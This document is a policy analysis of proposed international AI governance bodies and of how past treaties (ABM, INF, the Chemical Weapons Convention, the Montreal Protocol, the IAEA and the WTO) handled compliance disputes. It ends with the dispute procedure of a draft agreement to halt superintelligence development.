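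Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* suggests that democratic governments accept the companies' offer to write common standards and then give those standards legal force. That would restore the half of the FINRA model that disappeared between July and September.

### A club of regulators: the stability board

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and chair of the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018, wants a "technology stability board". Leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, set up the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, less than five months after they first met to deal with the financial crisis. After a US export ban forced Anthropic to shut down two of its models in June 2026, Carney compared dependence on a few AI models to the links between banks that spread losses in 2008, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares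 Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

The Financial Stability Board brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international institutions and groups of regulators, and consults about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). The United States and China are both members. Members agree on recommendations, carry them out under their own laws and review one another's progress, but the Board has no treaty and cannot punish anyone.

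The Financial Stability Board can work fairly fast compared with a treaty conference. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) described a June draft of non-binding practices for banks that use AI, which suggested treating agents as "synthetic employees". The Board published the final version on 15 October. That version dropped the phrase and warned that agents do not reason like humans, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

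A coordination body of this kind can't make a reluctant member act. Bank regulators agreed on the last part of their post-crisis capital rules in 2017 and meant to apply it from 2022, but Britain has put off most of its version until 2027. An AI board would have a deeper problem, because some of its most important members can't regulate. The bank regulators who meet in Basel have legal power over banks in their own countries, but the British and American institutes that test AI models have no comparable power over developers.

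The proposal has also moved away from its model, the Financial Stability Board, which does not examine banks. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said in September that the proposed board would evaluate AI models before release to see whether they do what they are meant to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. A board that tested models would need laboratories, computing power and access to the companies' secrets, none of which a small secretariat in Basel has. Carney's minimum is closer to what the Financial Stability Board does. He said in November that countries should at least develop ways of monitoring AI and share lessons about responding to incidents, as NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"* reported. On 3 December Solomon called the board urgent but would not say whether anyone had agreed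 to set it up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

### A treaty agency: the atomic model

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (July 2026) called for an international AI agency because they consider the technology too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states. Such proposals usually cite the IAEA as a model. OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA.

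The IAEA's founders designed its board to reflect both expertise and geography. Each year the outgoing board picks 13 members, mainly countries that are advanced in nuclear technology. The full membership elects the other 22 to two-year terms, so that every region is represented. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the budget needs two-thirds. No country has a veto, so in June 2025 the board was able to find Iran in breach of its inspection duties by 19 votes to 3, although Russia and China voted against. Members pay according to their means, and the United States has traditionally covered about a quarter of the regular budget.

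The agency's founding treaty took effect only after 18 countries had ratified it, including at least three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. This rule prevented countries without reactors from starting an agency that the nuclear powers would ignore, and an AI agreement could use a similar one. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and it came into being in July 1957.

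States accepted nuclear inspections partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency helped them use nuclear technology for power and medicine. Most later promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons. An AI agency would need a similar bargain, and the submissions to the Global Dialogue suggest what many governments would ask for in return.

The comparison fails on which countries would be inspected. The IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, to make sure they don't acquire any. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency would have to focus on the leading powers, because the dangerous models are in the United States and China. Both governments would also have to accept a board that could outvote them about their own laboratories, which neither has ever done for its weapons programme.

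### Certifying countries: the aviation model

Civil aviation avoids some of these objections. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each government licenses its own pilots and aircraft, and other governments must accept those licences if they meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Since 1999 the organisation has audited how every member government oversees aviation. For example, its auditors check the American regulator, and that regulator inspects Boeing.

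Other states put pressure on countries to meet international aviation standards. The United States assesses whether foreign regulators meet them, and if a regulator fails, that country's airlines cannot add flights to America. The United States downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and for more than two years Mexican airlines could not open new American routes, while their American competitors could. Mexico rewrote its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023.

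Trager and colleagues would apply this to civilian AI. An international organisation would set standards for national oversight and certify countries that met them. Members would refuse imports made using AI from uncertified countries and would stop selling those countries chips and other inputs. This design addresses the American complaint about sovereignty better than an inspectorate does, because foreign inspectors would not need to enter American laboratories. It also works without universal membership if the members' markets are big enough.

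However, certification requires oversight to audit, and the United States currently has little because it has no federal licensing of AI developers. Middle powers might also be afraid to use the sanction. A country whose hospitals and banks run on American models would hurt itself by banning them, and the export ban of June 2026 showed that Washington can cut off the supply first. The EU is probably the only market outside the two host countries that is large enough to try a ban.

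Mutual recognition also spreads a regulator's mistakes. American officials left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and other countries largely relied on the American certificate. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did. Certificates for AI oversight would likewise need a rule that lets any country stop relying on a certificate immediately.

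### A joint laboratory and a Chinese organisation

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for joint research. Each member state has one vote and pays in proportion to its national income, and together they spend more than a billion Swiss francs a year. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 to build machines that none of them could afford alone.

A joint AI laboratory could study safety in the open and share its findings. At the frontier, it would need models as strong as the companies' own. It would have to borrow these models or train them, and training them would make it another competitor in the race. It would also have to recruit people whom companies pay extremely well. European officials have used "CERN for AI" to describe a useful programme that gives scientists computing power but isn't a safety laboratory. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins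 calls for stronger oversight of AI*, reports that Canada is putting $150 million into Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, a small fraction of CERN's annual spending.

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and officials mentioned Shanghai as a possible seat. They emphasised sharing the technology with developing countries, which most governments had also told the UN they wanted. The World Internet Conference, based in China, mentioned the plan in its 2025 report but recommended a framework centred on the UN. The two could coexist if the new organisation handles aid and training while the UN handles rules. Western governments would probably not join a Shanghai body that set safety standards, just as China would probably not join a US-led one.

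### Inclusion against speed

A made-up example shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose a body wants to adopt a testing standard, and each draft takes three months to write and vote on. Each ordinary member has a 95% chance of accepting any draft, while the United States and China each have a 60% chance because they have more to lose. All members decide independently.

| Rule | Chance that a draft passes | Average time to a standard |
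|---|---|---|
| Consensus among 193 members | 0.002% | About 12,500 years |
| Consensus among 24 members | 12% | 26 months |
| Two-thirds of 193 | Nearly 100% | 3 months |
| Two-thirds of 193, including the US and China | 36% | 8 months |
| Two-thirds of 24, including the US and China | 36% | 8 months |

The first figure is unrealistic because diplomats consult before they vote and weaken the text until nobody objects, as they did at the AI summits. Requiring consensus in a large body therefore weakens agreements more than it delays them.

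A plain two-thirds majority is fast, but in 64% of cases at least one of the two most important countries would have voted against the standard. Requiring both countries' consent takes five months longer. Under that rule, the other 169 members add no delay, so a body can be large and reasonably quick if it does not require consensus.

The other members would resent such a privilege, but the main treaty on safety at sea includes a less blatant version. Its technical amendments take effect automatically unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. An AI treaty could count computing power instead of tonnage. But the UN Panel puts the American share of the largest AI clusters at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, so the United States could block an amendment by itself and China could not. China would be unlikely to sign such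 a treaty. The treaty would probably have to name the two countries after all, or set the blocking share low enough for either to reach alone.

### Who wants what

The American government objects more to authority over its companies than to meetings. Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A treaty agency conflicts with that position, but a forum or a club without legal powers does not, and the United States already belongs to one of each in other fields.

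China prefers the UN, where it can expect support from developing countries. It has good reason to distrust the alternative that American companies favour. Brookings quotes Hassabis as wanting a US-led standards body that cooperates closely with "the international democratic community", which excludes China. Such a body could still be useful among allies, but it could not reassure Beijing and Washington about each other.

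The middle powers, meaning influential countries without a leading AI developer, are the most eager for a new institution but the least able to make one effective. Their aims also differ. France wants its own frontier models and the ability to audit everyone else's, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Canada helped start the discussion, but when reporters asked Solomon whether the country was leading internationally, he pointed to domestic laws.

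Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both asked the Security Council for a global body that sets AI standards, according to Reporter.gr, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Meta would rather have each company answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The developers who want rules understandably want the United States to lead in writing them, since they know its officials and would have the most influence there.

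Britain may have the best opportunity to bring these positions together. It holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and intends to put AI at the top of the agenda. Prime Minister Burnham has asked the AI Security Institute to work with industry on new international standards, according to El Balad's *كارني يرحب بمبادرة رئيس الوزراء البريطاني لتعزيز التعاون الدولي بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The G20 includes the United States and China and can set up a club without a treaty, as it did in 2009, but its members' banks had just failed then. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that lasting regimes usually follow a disaster and seldom come from foresight. The break-ins of 2026 alarmed governments but did none of them much harm, so the leaders in Manchester would have to act before a disaster happens.

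## How existing treaties settle disputes

Members of any AI body that governments create will eventually accuse one another of breaking the rules. The UN Charter obliges states to settle disputes peacefully but lets them choose the method, from negotiation and inquiry to arbitration and courts. Most treaties set out some of these methods as a series of steps, and governments usually go no further than they must.

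### From a quiet question to a binding ruling

The table gives rough judgements of what each step adds and what it costs.

| Step | What happens | What it adds | Usual time | What the accused gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The two governments talk, usually in private | A chance to correct a mistake quietly | Days to months | Nothing |
| Clarification | One sends a formal question, which the other must answer by a deadline | A written answer that others can check later | Days or weeks | The option of silence |
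| Fact-finding | Inspectors or experts gather evidence | Facts from someone other than the accuser | Weeks to months | Control over what outsiders see |
| Committee | A few member governments review the case and recommend a remedy | The opinion of governments outside the quarrel | Months | Control over how others describe the case |
| Political council | Governments vote on whether there was a breach and what to do | A collective judgement, sometimes with penalties | Months to years | The outcome, unless it has a veto or enough friends |
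| Court or arbitration | Independent judges apply the treaty | A binding decision with reasons | One to several years | The outcome |

A government that settles during consultation can stop what it was doing without admitting it did anything wrong. This gets harder at each later step, because more people know about the accusation and a smaller share of them answer to the accused government.

The later steps also depend on the earlier ones, because members of a political council will tend to vote with their allies if nobody has established the facts. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, adds that fact-finding doesn't require a dispute. Inspectors can visit routinely, so letting them in doesn't imply that a government has broken the treaty.

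### A private commission and a radar in Siberia

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. They handled disputes through a Standing Consultative Commission, where they could discuss compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Sharing information was voluntary. No outsider took part, and neither side could outvote the other. Either party could withdraw with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

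Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), the American and Soviet governments each appointed a commissioner and a deputy. The commission had to meet at least twice a year, and either commissioner could request an extra session. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) lists eight sessions in the first three years. The two sides agreed to keep the proceedings private, which American officials believed made the exchanges franker. American officials reported that in every case they raised in those early years, the Soviet activity stopped or further information settled the concern.

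In 1983 the United States brought the commission a harder case, a complaint about a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, so that they could not guide interceptors over the country itself. This one was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet land, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

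Soviet officials replied that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty permitted. But in an internal Soviet note, Katayev (1986) conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. The official denials continued for almost three more years.

The Soviet government let three members of the US Congress visit the site in 1987. They found that the radar was in the wrong place and facing the wrong way, but would be poor at guiding interceptors or tracking satellites. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, conclude that its military significance was questionable. They point out that the United States had its own reasons to publicise the violation. President Reagan had just announced a missile defence programme that the ABM Treaty did not allow, and a Soviet violation helped him answer his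 critics. The Soviet Union in turn accused the United States of violations involving its radars in Greenland and Britain, and Podvig and Woolf think these accusations had some technical merit.

By 1988 the Americans were discussing whether to declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough under international law to let the other side suspend or end a treaty. In July, Powell told Reagan in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue* that his advisers were split. At the treaty's review conference in August, the United States warned in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) that it might declare a material breach. It also ruled out any new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar stood, and said that stopping construction would not be enough.

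Diplomats looked for a way to make it easier for the Soviet Union to give up its Krasnoyarsk radar. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* discusses letting the Soviet Union dismantle the radar and build a space facility on the site. Soviet officials had considered dismantling the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. In September 1989 President Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" had openly violated the treaty. He implied that the military had misled the country's leaders.

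The dispute over the Soviet radar took six years to settle. The commission kept the question open and helped both sides agree on what the radar was, but Gorbachev gave way because he wanted the new arms treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Reagan, had dismissed the commission as "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" when the real problem was violations. Duffy and Loukiantzev judge it more favourably, finding that it resolved disputes productively except when political relations were most hostile. That exception is serious because rivals need the procedure most at such times.

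The delay did little damage because the radar never went into operation and satellites could confirm that it was idle. An AI developer, however, could finish a forbidden training run in a few months, and satellites would not show what the AI model had learned. Gan's model of an AI pause does not allow for a dispute that slow.

A private commission can also bend a rule that both sides would rather not enforce. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) barred both sides from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested a version of a single-warhead missile that carried several warheads and declared it a new type. The United States chose not to dispute this, and the treaty's commission agreed that Russia would mark the new launchers with paint and attach a red box to each new missile's container so that inspectors could tell the new missiles from the old ones.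 A court would have found it hard to accept this arrangement because, according to Podvig and Woolf, the new missile could well have counted as a militarily significant violation.

### How the INF Treaty ended

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty had a similar commission but still collapsed.

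The United States concluded that Russia had tested a cruise missile, the 9M729, from a fixed launcher to a range of more than 500 kilometres and then from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia said the missile tested at long range was not the 9M729, so the dispute was about whether Russia had tested one missile or two.

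American officials first raised Russia's alleged violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2013 and made it public in 2014. The treaty's commission did not meet to discuss technical details until late 2016. The United States named the missile only in late 2017 and explained the alleged violation publicly a year later. It shared its evidence with some NATO allies but never with Russia. In February 2019 it gave notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended that August.

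Podvig and Woolf are virtually certain that Russia knew which missile the Americans meant. But the secrecy let Russia say it had nothing specific to answer, and unlike in the radar dispute, the two sides never agreed on the basic facts. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so nobody could settle the question by measuring a missile. The Obama administration also seems to have wanted Russia to admit the violation before discussing a remedy. Shevardnadze had admitted the radar violation only after the Soviet Union decided to give up the radar.

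Better evidence might not have been enough. Russia had expressed reservations about the treaty, the Trump administration was sceptical of arms control in general, and neither stood to lose a prospective agreement comparable to START.

### Deadlines and surprise inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives an accused government much less room to delay. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, a complaint can go through these steps:

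1. A member that doubts another's compliance asks it directly. The other must reply within 10 days, with enough information to resolve the doubt and an explanation of how it does so.
2. The member can also ask through the Executive Council, a body of 41 governments. The Council forwards the question within 24 hours, the accused has 10 days, and the Council passes on the answer within another 24 hours.
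3. If the answer is inadequate, the member can ask again, and the Council can have experts examine the evidence. The member can then request a special session of the Council.
4. After 60 days, or sooner if the matter is urgent, it can request a special session of all the members.

The member can skip all of this and demand a challenge inspection, which sends international inspectors to any site in the accused country. The accused gets as little as 12 hours' notice. The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

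An accused government can block a finding of breach more easily than an inspection. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council can decide whether a member state has complied. Such a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the Council, or 28 members, so it fails if 14 vote no or abstain. The Convention's negotiators had disagreed about whether the Council should make these judgements or leave them to each government.

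No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, though there have been occasions for one. In the Convention's early years, the United States accused Iran of violating it but did not ask for an inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes the April 2018 gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma, which killed about 43 people but did not prompt a request either.

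Accusers have several reasons not to request an inspection. They must give the information behind their suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. The Convention's annex on verification lets the accused keep inspectors off the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive, so the accused may have about five days from the first warning to move or clean up evidence. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared. An accuser may also have to open its own chemical plants and military bases to a retaliatory inspection. If the Council decides that the accuser's request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay towards the inspection.

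Quieter methods have often been good enough. Trapp reports that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons successfully managed many shortcomings through informal clarification, technical help and deadlines set by its Council. The organisation also created special missions to investigate alleged attacks in Syria. After the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, Britain asked it to confirm which chemical the attackers had used, and its experts could do this without entering Russia.

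Clarification is also limited because a deadline can force a government to answer but can't ensure that the answer is useful. In October 2021, 45 governments used Article IX to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within days, well before the deadline, but mainly asked questions of its own. Trapp thinks the procedures worked well until the attacks in Syria, after which geopolitical quarrels divided the governments that had to judge the evidence.

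It is hard to say whether the unused inspections are a failure, because the possibility of one may have deterred violations that nobody can count. But the first request would now be a dramatic accusation instead of a routine check, and each year without one probably makes it more so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes challenge inspections among the ways its proposed coalition would locate AI chips. To keep these inspections routine, members may need to use them early and often, on sites that nobody seriously suspects.

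### A committee that offers help

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 on ozone-depleting chemicals treats a breach first as a problem to solve. Its members adopted a provisional compliance procedure in 1990 and a permanent one in 1992. An Implementation Committee of ten governments, two from each region of the world, tries to find an "amicable solution". Another member can bring a case, and so can the treaty's secretariat if a country's annual data look wrong. A government can also report itself if it has tried in good faith to comply and can't.

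When one member complains about another, the secretariat has two weeks to forward the complaint, and the accused member normally has three months to reply. The file goes to the committee within six months, even if no reply has come. The committee recommends what to do, with any members involved in the case excluded from the vote, and the full meeting of the parties decides. The meeting can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

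Russia's case tested the procedure in 1995. That May, Russia told the other parties that it and several other former communist countries could not stop producing and using the main chemicals by the deadline of 1 January 1996. It was asking for more time and did not regard its statement as an admission of breach, but the committee treated it as a self-report. In December the parties recorded that Russia would be in breach the following year. They supported international funding for its factories and refrigerator makers, on condition that it reported its data and progress. They also restricted its exports of the chemicals, because cheap Russian supplies could have undermined the phase-out elsewhere. Russia objected to the restrictions, but the parties adopted the decision anyway.

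The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, paid for much of the conversion, and ten governments contributed to a special programme to close the factories. Russia stopped production in December 2000, almost five years late.

Seven months passed between Russia's statement and the decision, which is quick for diplomacy. The committee could work with Russia because Russia was poor rather than secretive, and because substitutes for the chemicals were already on sale. Russia received money for cooperating and would have risked losing it by defying the committee.

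This approach would suit a government that has joined an AI agreement but lacks the staff to audit its developers. It would do much less about a government secretly training a forbidden model, because such a government would not report itself or be tempted by offers of technical assistance.

### Referral to the Security Council

When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) finds that a country's nuclear records don't match what inspectors saw, it first quietly asks the country to explain. According to *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), inspectors treat a discrepancy more seriously if it involves enough material for a bomb, such as eight kilograms of plutonium. The agency has no spies of its own, so it also uses intelligence from governments to find hidden sites.

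The Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* describes what the International Atomic Energy Agency's founding statute requires if a country's explanation fails. Inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors, which must report it to the UN Security Council. But under the standard inspection agreement, the Board only "may" report when it can't verify that a country has kept its nuclear material in peaceful use. UNIDIR explains that, in practice, the Board decides for itself whether to report a case.

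The Board has used this discretion. UNIDIR counts eight cases that came before the Board, and Fisher (2023) counts six that the Board reported to the Security Council, all but South Korea and Egypt. South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. The government disclosed this and cooperated with the inspectors, and in 2004 the Board expressed serious concern but took no further action. This looks proportionate, though a country that the Board did refer could fairly call it lenient treatment of an American ally.

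In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. In November 2003 the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had concealed parts of its nuclear programme for 18 years. The agency's Board waited while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran, which suspended enrichment for a time. In September 2005 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but put off reporting it to the Security Council. In February 2006, three and a half years after the exiles' announcement, the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran. The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December.

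The delay was deliberate, since a referral would have harmed the talks. The votes also show that a political body, unlike a consultative commission, can act on an accusation over the accused country's objections. Iran was present and argued against the accusation, but it could neither stop it nor appeal to judges. Fisher notes that nobody has ever used the arbitration clauses in inspection agreements, and the standard clause excludes a finding by the Board that it can't verify a country's nuclear material.

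But referral did not settle the dispute. Iran expanded its enrichment while under sanctions, accepted limits in a 2015 agreement and began exceeding them in 2019, a year after the United States left the agreement. The Board again found Iran in breach in June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. Israel had been planning the attack for months, so the vote probably didn't cause it. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, which left the agency with less information than it had before the vote.

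The Security Council's five permanent members can block action against friendly countries as well as against themselves. In June 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board reported Syria to the Council over a suspected secret reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier. Russia and China opposed action, and the Council took none. This defect would be far worse for an AI agreement, because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have vetoes. A referral could put pressure on a third country with a secret data centre, but either power could block action against itself.

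### Binding rulings on trade

The World Trade Organization (WTO) comes closest to having a real court, under dispute rules that took effect in 1995. A member that thinks another has broken a trade agreement must first consult that member, usually for up to 60 days. It can then demand a panel, normally of three experts, who are supposed to report within six to nine months. The losing side can appeal on points of law to a standing Appellate Body, which is supposed to rule within 90 days.

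Under the system that preceded the WTO, members adopted a panel's report by consensus, so the loser could block it. WTO members now adopt a report automatically unless all of them, including the winner, object. If the loser doesn't comply within a reasonable time, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs that match the damage. Members also approve that request automatically unless all of them object.

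The system worked as designed in a dispute over steel. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The European Union complained within days, and seven other members, including China, also brought cases. A panel found the tariffs illegal, and the Appellate Body agreed in November 2003. The EU had prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, chosen partly for their effect in politically important states. Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December 2003, 21 months after the first complaint.

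Any member of the World Trade Organization can still veto the appointment of an appeal judge, because appointments require every member's agreement. American officials had complained for years that the judges missed their own deadlines and invented obligations that governments had never accepted. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and the Trump administration then blocked all new appointments. On 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, and an appeal requires three.

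Since then, a government that loses before a panel has been able to block the ruling by appealing to a body that can't meet. Members can't adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending. In September 2020 a panel found that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules, and the United States appealed the next month. Indonesia and India have also blocked rulings this way. The EU, China, Japan and others have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators, but the United States has not joined them.

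The WTO's experience shows that taking away a member's veto over rulings achieves little if the member can still veto the appointment of judges, the budget or anything else that rulings need to take effect. An AI agreement could guard against this by letting judges stay in office until they are replaced, or by letting a large majority of members appoint them.

### The five designs compared

| | Who may complain | Who finds the facts | Time taken in the main case | Can the accused block it? | Result |
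|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | Either of the two parties | Each party for itself | Six years | Yes | Soviet Union dismantled the radar; a similar commission could not save the INF Treaty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | The accused's answers, then inspectors | 10 days for an answer; inspectors on site about 5 days after notice, on paper | Not the inspection, without 31 of 41 votes; a finding, with 14 members on its side | No challenge inspection requested |
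| Montreal Protocol | Any member, the secretariat or the country itself | The secretariat and committee, mostly from the country's own data | Seven months to a decision, over five years to a remedy | No | Russia stopped production with foreign money |
| Atomic Energy Agency | The agency's inspectors, often using governments' intelligence | The inspectors | Three and a half years to referral | Not at the Board; at the Security Council, with a veto | Sanctions on Iran but no lasting settlement |
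| World Trade Organization | Any member | A panel | 21 months | Not until December 2019; now by appealing | United States lifted its steel tariffs; later rulings against it are stuck |

Formal deadlines are a poor guide to how long a dispute takes. Governments resolved the radar and Russian cases when the accused state wanted something it could get only by complying, which was a new treaty in the first case and money to close factories in the second. Bush's decision on steel was similar, except that he was avoiding a loss. Iran also received offers, but it never trusted that complying would bring lasting relief, and the American withdrawal in 2018 gave it a reason not to.

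### Why trade treaties accept courts and security treaties avoid them

Governments can tolerate losing a trade case. The loser changes a tariff or accepts retaliation of about the same value, and trade continues. In arms control, when one side builds a banned missile, the obvious response is for the other to build one too, which leaves no treaty to enforce. A steel exporter can survive 21 months of illegal tariffs, but a government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage won't wait that long for a judgment.

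Judges also need evidence that both sides can see. Governments publish their tariffs, so trade lawyers mostly argue about what the rules mean. The American case against the 9M729 missile rested on evidence that the United States would not show Russia, and no fair court could have ruled on evidence hidden from the accused.

Trade disputes are common, so governments expect to be on both sides of them. The United States has brought more than 120 WTO cases and defended more than 150. A government in that position benefits from a fair judge even if it sometimes loses. Accusations under security treaties, by contrast, are rare, and the same few governments tend to make them.

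The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have both rejected international rulings on security matters, and neither is likely to let an international court decide what its AI laboratories may do. In the 1980s Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice for supporting rebels and mining its harbours. The United States withdrew from the case, ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction and, after losing in 1986, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. China refused to take part when the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea, and it rejected the tribunal's 2016 ruling.

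Trade tribunals struggle to settle disputes that involve national security. WTO rules let a member take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. In December 2022, panels rejected that defence of American tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States replied that the WTO should not judge its security. China brought a complaint the same month against American export controls on advanced chips, and the United States again objected that national security was not a matter for the WTO to review.

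The chip complaint shows how an AI agreement might not fit completely into either tradition. If members certify one another's models for sale and one member refuses a certified model, a trade panel could probably handle the dispute. But if one member accuses another of hiding a data centre, no panel of judges would get to see the satellite images or the building.

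## A dispute procedure for an AI agreement, step by step

A government that suspects a rival of hiding a data centre needs an answer within weeks and evidence it can show to others. Researchers have drafted a procedure for such cases. How well it would work depends partly on what the dispute is about.

### What members would argue about

An agreement that limits the size of training runs will probably count operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Suppose a developer trains an existing model twice, using 6 × 10²² operations each time. The draft's definitions don't settle whether these are two legal runs or one illegal run, so a developer and a foreign inspector could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the developer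 broke the agreement.

Members would also argue about whether someone had declared all the hardware. The draft makes governments register any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. The H100 was common in AI data centres in 2025, when 16 of them cost about $500,000. Three servers with eight H100s each count as one group if they are in the same building. If they are on opposite sides of a street, whether they count as one group depends on the cable between them and on whether they work together.

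Deadlines for reporting incidents would cause arguments about whether to count from when a developer notices an incident or from when its government hears of it. The draft requires a government that discovers a forbidden training run to report and halt it, but sets no deadline.

Some disputes would be about what the agreement's wording means. The draft forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence and calls for governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, and honest governments could interpret either phrase differently. The draft deals with this partly by letting a technical body answer researchers' questions about what is allowed. Anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is also presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser doesn't have to prove intent.

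Inspectors can help settle disputes about chips and training runs, but someone also needs the authority to interpret the agreement's wording, preferably before a dispute over it starts.

### Article XI of the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They concede that there is no political will for it and offer the draft as an illustration.

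Under Article XI, a dispute would go through these steps:

1. Any member may raise a concern about another, including about an ambiguous situation. It notifies the accused and sends copies to the head of the technical body and to the Executive Council.
2. The accused acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides an explanation within five days.
3. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the accuser may ask the Council to clarify and judge it. The accuser may also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site.
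4. The Council shares the relevant information it has. It may ask the technical body to collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
5. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the accused's AI activities, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

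Only members, not companies or researchers, can start this process. A whistleblower can still report to the technical body or to any member government, and mistreating a whistleblower is itself a violation.

The Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, decides by consensus. The technical body runs the chip registers, coordinates inspections and proposes rule changes. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. In urgent cases the head of the technical body can change some limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

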